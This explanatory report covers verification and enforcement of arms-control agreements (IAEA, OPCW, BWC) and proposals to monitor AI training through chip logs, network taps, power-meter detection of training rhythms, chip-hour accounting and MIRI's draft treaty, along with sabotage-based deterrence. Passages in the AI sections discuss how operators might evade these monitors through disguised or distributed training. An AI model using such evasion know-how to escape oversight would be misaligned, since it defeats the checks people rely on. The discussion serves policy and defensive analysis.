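The IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, after Iraq had shown how little inspectors could learn by checking only declared material. A state that adopts it has to report much more, including uranium mines, research on nuclear fuel that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can usually visit these places at 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there within two hours. They can also take samples at other places to check for undeclared work.

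The protocol protects secrets through "managed access", which lets the host cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route as long as they can still answer their question. The host can also reject individual inspectors. Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside inspection body can ease the trade-off between access and secrecy, but only if both sides trust it to keep their secrets and report what it finds.

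Nuclear sites are well suited to inspection because they are usually separate from other military work. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw an advantage in proving that their country was not building a bomb.

More than 140 states now have the Additional Protocol in force, but it is voluntary. Iran applied it without ratifying it, stopped in February 2021, and restricted inspectors further after Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a procedure for resolving disputes over access to undeclared sites, which could take up to 24 days. It did not include regular monitoring of military bases. Coe and Vaynman think such monitoring would have given the United States useful targeting information.

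The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further on paper. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), routinely visits declared sites, and by July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

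The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, but it can take up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them into the site. In the meantime, it has to record the vehicles that leave. Inspectors normally have 84 hours inside, and the host can cover displays, shut down computers and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which they choose at random.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal intelligence to justify the request, and could face a retaliatory demand to inspect its own sites. If a guilty state used the five days to remove evidence, the inspection would make that state look innocent. The accuser would lose credibility, and the council could make it pay for the inspection if it judged the request abusive.

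Governments have preferred less confrontational methods than challenge inspections. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain invited the OPCW to take samples there instead of demanding an inspection in Russia. American law also weakens the rule that no country can refuse a challenge inspection, because it lets the president block one that may threaten national security. Challenge inspections may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

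From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have given it inspectors. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. Biotechnology makes both objections hard to answer, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. But Daley points out that the talks also failed because of ordinary disputes over export controls and research on defences against biological attack.

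Britain, the United States and Russia had already tried inspecting one another after the exposure of Biopreparat. In 1994 Russian experts visited commercial plants in the West, including some owned by Pfizer. The visits stopped because the three governments could not agree on access to military laboratories, the most important places to inspect.

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group whose subjects included compliance and verification. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the convention. Daley notes that the convention still had no standing verification system by August 2026.

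### What inspectors would see in an AI data centre

Inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them, so a foreign government would need records of the work. These might include a company's code, training data or model weights.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

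| Layer | What it would provide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of what each chip ran | Basic features exist, but need much stronger protection |
| Taps on network cables | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Needs new equipment and analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Physical evidence of how hard the chips worked | Needs secure equipment and tests |
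| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start now |
| Interviews | Staff accounts that inspectors can compare | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Information from spies and intercepted messages | Already in use |

The layers that governments could use now rely on people, and their success depends on staff loyalty and luck. The technical layers could produce more systematic evidence, but a skilled operator could probably still evade them. Combining different layers could reveal what one alone would miss. If a log records the chips as idle but the power meter shows that they were busy, inspectors can ask about that discrepancy.

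*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains how inspectors could also account for the chips' time. The operator declares every large job, and the inspectors rerun random parts of the work to check that they get the same results. They then add up the verified hours to see how much of the chips' time is accounted for.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can verify 7 million of those, 200,000 remain unexplained, or less than 3 per cent. At the training speed implied by Parshall's estimates for hidden sites, those unexplained chip-hours are enough for about 6 × 10²³ operations. Over two months, such gaps could add up to more than the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty. Enforcing a strict limit would therefore require very precise accounts of chip use.

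To rerun declared computing jobs, inspectors need a computer that both sides trust. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre whose hardware and software each side could examine beforehand. It would run copies of the jobs and, ideally, release only a verdict. Inspectors would not have to read the code, but a hidden flaw in the data centre could expose the secrets of every company that used it.

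Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They think so even though they assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices. In their view, agreements to pool resources for a shared project can already be verified, partly because the members of a joint institution can see how it uses those resources.

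A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a slow link to the outside. The group could send text answers to users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not the code. Rahman found that training might work over something like home broadband, so the limit would have to be very tight. That may be feasible for text, which needs little bandwidth, but images and video need far more.

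### The draft treaty from MIRI

Under MIRI's draft, inspections begin at the chip factories. Inspectors might install cameras, count components at different stages of production, and check that workers dispose of defective parts. They would then track the chips to declared data centres.

Anyone training a model with more than 10²² operations would have to report it and hand over all the code. Inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, probably with the help of automated tools. The United States and China might also place auditors permanently inside companies that used to do AI research. MIRI compares these auditors to the two government inspectors based at each American nuclear power plant.

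Inspectors could already count chips and confirm that they are switched off, though the owner can't use them while they are off. But MIRI acknowledges that nobody has yet built secure hardware that can detect forbidden work on a running chip. MIRI has also not settled on a workable definition of the research the treaty would ban.

MIRI expects governments to accept intrusive checks if their leaders come to believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. This is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's model, in which states tolerate more exposure if having no agreement would be disastrous for both. But both governments would have to share that belief. If one of them thought it could win the race safely, it would have little reason to let a rival's auditors into its best laboratory. An auditor with enough access to confirm that OpenAI had stopped its research would also learn a great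 deal about its products.

### Finding training in a site's power use

A power meter reveals much less than an auditor who can read the code. Ordinary large-scale training makes a site's power use rise and fall about once a second, whereas power use is less regular when the chips are answering users' questions.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. It needs only a meter on the site's power supply that takes at least two readings a second, and it does not rely on reports from the operator. In simulations, the method found nearly all undisguised training runs within five minutes, with few false alarms. Disguised training was harder to detect quickly, but the method caught most of it over a day. Avoiding detection also made the training much more expensive.

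The data came from a model of a data centre, not a real one. The method detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm can trigger it. Parshall found that false alarms make this kind of search impractical across a national grid. They would matter less at a few hundred declared sites, where inspectors could ask the operator to explain them. Kimpson and colleagues studied conventional training, in which all the chips work in step, so the results may not apply to newer training methods.

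### When better monitoring means better spying

Even a power meter's readings might show a rival how often a laboratory starts large training runs and how long they last. Daley argues that AI makes this problem worse, because the software that looks for forbidden training can also combine harmless-looking records with satellite images, job advertisements and publications to work out a laboratory's plans. A rival can also store the records and analyse them again years later with better AI.

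Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying releases less data, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying with an agreement. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitoring system can therefore make agreement less likely if it improves spying more than it improves the detection of cheating.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means separating the proof of compliance from everything else the equipment could collect. The host could also check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. The missile sensor of 1987 worked similarly, but its task was simpler because a banned missile has a fixed size and shape, while training methods keep changing. Daley calls it conjecture that filterability would work against a hostile state.

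Daley also wants experts to test claims that a country could evade the rules. They would agree on their assumptions in advance, disclose their funding and have others repeat the tests. For sensitive work, they would publish the conclusions and the range of uncertainty but not the methods, to avoid helping evaders. This would make it harder for opponents to treat every imaginable trick as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and one that distrusted the experts could ignore them.

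The last proposal is to test monitoring systems jointly before negotiations begin. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley says that would take too long for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first. The power meter would be a good place to start, because a company could install one at a real data centre without waiting for a treaty. One team could use the readings to look for signs of AI training, while another tried to find out what else the readings revealed.

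## Acting on a violation once it is found

In January 1961 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were still arguing about how many inspections a ban on nuclear tests would need. In *After Detection* (1961), Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms-control agency, asked what would happen after an inspection found a violation. He argued that a government thinking of cheating considers both its chance of being caught and what other countries will do if they find out. If it expects them to do little, even certain detection will not deter it.

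The formula for deterring smugglers gives an idea of how much it matters whether governments act on violations. Suppose inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation, but other governments act on only one in ten of those they hear about. The chance of punishment is then 9.5 per cent, so the punishment must be more than nine times as large as the cheater's gain. If governments always acted, a punishment slightly larger than a nineteenth of the gain would be enough to deter cheating.

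Iklé saw several reasons to expect a weak response to a violation. The accused government can dispute the evidence until the public loses interest, and leaders who signed the treaty may not want to admit it has failed. If the injured country only restarts its own weapons programme, the cheater ends up roughly where it would have been without a treaty, but with a head start.

Something similar had happened in the 1930s. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and would bring back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Britain protested, but three months later it signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 per cent the size of Britain's.

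### From private protest to air strikes

| Response | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private challenge | Influence over the accused government | Giving it time to hide the work |
| Publicity | Evidence that the accuser can afford to reveal | Losing the source |
| Sanctions | Cooperation from the main trading partners | Trade moves to countries that do not take part |
| Referral to the Security Council | A majority on the IAEA's board, then nine Council votes and no veto | Long delay, then deadlock |
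| Sabotage | Secret access to the equipment | Retaliation, for a delay that may be short |
| Force | A known target within reach | War, and the loss of inspections |

A private challenge works best on a country that depends on the challenger. In 1988 a Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been spying for the CIA fled to the United States. Washington then pressed Taiwan, which relied on American arms, to shut down a research reactor that could have made plutonium for a bomb, and Taiwan complied. The Soviet Union had no such reason to give way when Britain and the United States protested about Biopreparat.

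The best-known act of sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer virus that probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the centrifuges within months, and the virus spread to computers in many other countries.

A military strike can destroy a facility without ending the programme behind it. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards, and the following year Iraqi physicists began secret work on uranium enrichment. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or persuaded Saddam Hussein to try harder.

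### When governments choose not to act

A government may also know about a violation and decide that something else matters more. In the 1980s American intelligence knew a good deal about Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. From 1985 American law allowed most aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Pakistan was helping the United States arm the resistance to Soviet troops in Afghanistan, and Presidents Reagan and Bush gave the certification each year until 1989, when the troops left. Bush refused to give it in 1990.

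Trade negotiations can have the same effect. In April 2018 BIS barred ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from buying American goods for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to stop its main operations within weeks. President Trump, who was negotiating with China over trade, then asked the Commerce Department to help the company back into business, and BIS lifted the ban that July in return for a $1 billion fine and other conditions. In 2025 BIS suspended its affiliates rule as part of a trade truce.

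Such bargains are sometimes justified. A country that expects to stay under sanctions whatever it does has no reason to comply, and the hope of ending its isolation helped persuade Libya to disarm. But other violators learn from each bargain that they may be able to negotiate their way out of a penalty.

### North Korea and the end of the UN panel

Other governments have had evidence of North Korea's violations for more than 30 years. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that samples of its plutonium did not match its declaration. The United States considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon in 1994, but a war could have devastated Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. The United States instead negotiated a freeze that stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon until late 2002. North Korea then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

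The Security Council adopted ten resolutions imposing or tightening sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. In the same years North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles, according to a document published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. From 2009 a UN panel of experts, including some from China and Russia, investigated how North Korea was evading the sanctions. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, when Russian forces were already firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine.

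The panel's mandate ended that April, though the sanctions remain in force. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to take over the work. It had published three reports by late 2026.

The first, in May 2025, covered military cooperation with Russia. It found that North Korea had supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million artillery shells and rockets, and more than 11,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. The second, that October, covered cybercrime. It estimated that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, as reported in Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The US State Department later put the total for the year above $2 billion,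 according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

The third report, the MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad, in at least 17 countries, although the Council ordered every country to send such workers home by 2019. Russia disguises some of them as students, and some build military drones there. The MSMT estimates that the workers earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

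These figures are rough. The low estimates imply more than $12,000 per worker, but the MSMT puts average annual wages in Russia at $7,500 and thinks pay in China, where most of the workers are, is often much lower. IT workers, who can earn up to $10,000 a month, may explain part of the gap. By any of these estimates, hacking brought in more than twice as much as labour.

The MSMT has no mandate from the Council. It relies on public sources and on information from its members, which are the United States and partner countries, so governments that distrust Washington can easily dismiss its findings. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members seem to give the MSMT less authority than they would give a body the Council had created. The team tries to compensate by giving countries a chance to respond before it names them, and it contacted 35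 governments about the labour report. It can also publish findings without Russian or Chinese approval, which the old panel often struggled to do.

The MSMT's members want the Council to restore the panel, according to a joint statement reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *September 16, 2026* (2026). That would make the evidence harder to dismiss, but it would not solve the main problem, which is that nearly all the workers are in China and Russia, either of which can veto any penalty for hosting them. By mid-2026 the Council could not even agree on who should chair its North Korea sanctions committee.

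Sanctions have not stopped North Korea's weapons programme. In April 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, put the country's arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads and said it was probably building another enrichment plant. Sanctions may still have made the programme smaller or slower. But a human rights group reported in June that North Korea's banned coal exports had recovered without UN oversight, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reported that in October the United States, Australia and the European Union welcomed one another's new sanctions, which North Korea called "futile".

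### What inspectors can still verify in Iran

Other governments used almost every response in the table against Iran. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

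UN sanctions returned that September through a procedure called snapback, which the Security Council had approved along with the 2015 nuclear agreement. If a party to the agreement complained, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran as they normally would. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in late August. Six resolutions came back into force, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), and they require Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran rejects the procedure as unlawful.

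On 9 September, before the sanctions returned, Iran had agreed on a plan for new inspections. It took no steps to carry it out, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and formally cancelled it in November after another critical vote by the board. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that killed Iran's supreme leader. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By late November inspectors still had access only to the Bushehr power plant.

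| | Before the June 2025 strikes | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg by the IAEA's estimate, of which it had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and location unknown |
| The three operating enrichment plants | Open to inspectors | Destroyed or badly damaged, no access |
| A fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June, with a visit planned for the next day | Never inspected, exact location unknown |
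| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 | No access |
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Open to inspectors | Inspected in September |
| Ten other sites that the June 2025 strikes did not affect | Open to inspectors | No access |

Bushehr is the least worrying of these sites because it runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5 per cent. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent is close to weapons grade and would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA should check such material every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), so by mid-November it had missed about 17 checks in a row.

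Satellites have done little to replace inspections. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed regular traffic outside the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency and Western governments believed at the time that most of the material had survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

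The strikes therefore reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium at known sites, but made it much harder to tell how much uranium it has and where. Before the attacks, inspectors had verified 98 per cent of the most dangerous material. The second war left the IAEA's assessment almost unchanged in June 2026, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). The attacks only partly explain the uncertainty, since the agency had already lost track of Iran's centrifuges in 2021. A small stock of uranium and some centrifuges in an unknown place would be enough for a secret programme, and nobody outside Iran can now rule that out.

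Iran says it cannot resume normal inspections while the American president threatens to attack again. Its nuclear chief has also refused inspections of the bombed sites until the IAEA condemns the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026). Iran also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. Its fear of attack is reasonable, but fear for the bombed sites does not explain why it has closed ten undamaged ones. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the four Western powers accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say there is no technical obstacle to inspections.

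In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. The referral imposes no new sanctions, and Russia and China could veto any proposed later, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

### Whether there is time to respond

A response can stop a programme only if it arrives before the programme succeeds. Counting from the day the secret work begins, this requires

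detection time + decision time + response time < time to finish.

Israel met this condition with Syria's reactor. Detection took about six years, but Israel bombed the reactor before it started operating, about six months after Israel is thought to have obtained the photographs from inside the building.

Governments acting together are usually slower. An exile group revealed Natanz in August 2002, but the Security Council did not impose its first sanctions on Iran until December 2006. In the latest dispute, the board took 15 months after finding a violation to refer it to the Council. It delayed partly to give Iran time to cooperate, but the delay would have been dangerous if Iran had been close to a bomb.

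Snapback took 30 days once Britain, France and Germany had started it, because the Council had agreed on the penalty ten years earlier. Agreeing on a response in advance is probably the easiest way to save time. It also makes the threat more believable, which was Iklé's concern. But governments may then have to carry out a penalty that no longer suits the situation.

Inspectors also need to leave time for a response when they plan their visits. Parshall's figures imply about 5,300 visits over two years to catch a hidden AI training run of 10²⁶ operations. But if the run also takes two years, inspectors might not find the site until the last day. To leave six months for a decision and a response, they would have to make the same visits in 18 months, or about 290 a month instead of 220.

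### Why AI leaves less room for delay

If a government discovers a nuclear programme after the first bomb is built, it can still try to limit how many more follow, because each one needs more uranium or plutonium. By contrast, a trained AI model can be copied in minutes, and once copies exist in several places, destroying the data centre where it was trained will not get rid of it.

Even a late cutoff of new chips would hurt the developer, which needs chips to run the model and many more to run thousands of copies at once or to train a successor. But the chips already in the country would keep working.

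It is also harder to say when an AI project is finished. Uranium inspectors can measure enrichment and estimate how long a country would need to make a bomb. An AI model improves throughout its training, and its developers cannot always predict what it will be able to do. Governments that agreed on the facts could still spend months arguing about whether a project had become dangerous enough to stop.

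### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that if any country tried to gain dominance through superintelligent AI, rivals that feared the result would sabotage the project before it was finished. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They reason that if every government knows its project would be sabotaged, none should try. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

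Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe responses that start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those fail, a rival could openly attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. To make the arrangement more stable, they want governments to make clear in advance which responses would follow which steps. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting rivals see enough of one another's projects to avoid panic.

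This proposal deals with Iklé's problem more directly than most. It needs no Security Council vote, and a government that believes its survival is at stake has a strong reason to act. Covert sabotage could also begin within days if the attacker had prepared its access beforehand.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, members could start with trade restrictions and go as far as cyberattacks or the destruction of chips and data centres, including in countries that had not joined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had already argued in TIME in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. But the UN Charter generally prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a treaty cannot take that protection away from a country that has not signed it.

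A government could easily attack by mistake. In the earlier hypothetical example, even a government that saw both warning signs before bombing would be wrong almost one time in four. Such errors are more likely with AI because training a dangerous model and training a commercial one can look the same from outside. Sabotage that only ruins a training run does less damage if the suspicion proves false, which is a good reason to prefer it to bombing.

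Escalation is a greater danger. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The leading AI projects are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. The closest precedent is the American debate in 1963 and 1964 about attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test. President Johnson decided against it, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. A threat to bomb an American or Chinese data centre may be just as hard to carry out, and it would not deter a rival that doubted the attack would happen.

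Sabotage is more believable, but repeated cyberattacks could also lead to war. The target would learn to build better defences and hide its next project, as Iran did after its known plants became vulnerable. A government that expects attacks also has less reason to accept inspections, because attackers could find their targets in the same register of data centres that proves its compliance.

Finally, the attacker has to find the project. Large data centres are easy to see, so deterrence by sabotage should work best while leading models need enormous sites. It would work much less well against distributed training. Even a declared site can be hard to find. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a senior diplomat said the location of Iran's fourth enrichment plant was still unknown 17 months after Iran had declared it.
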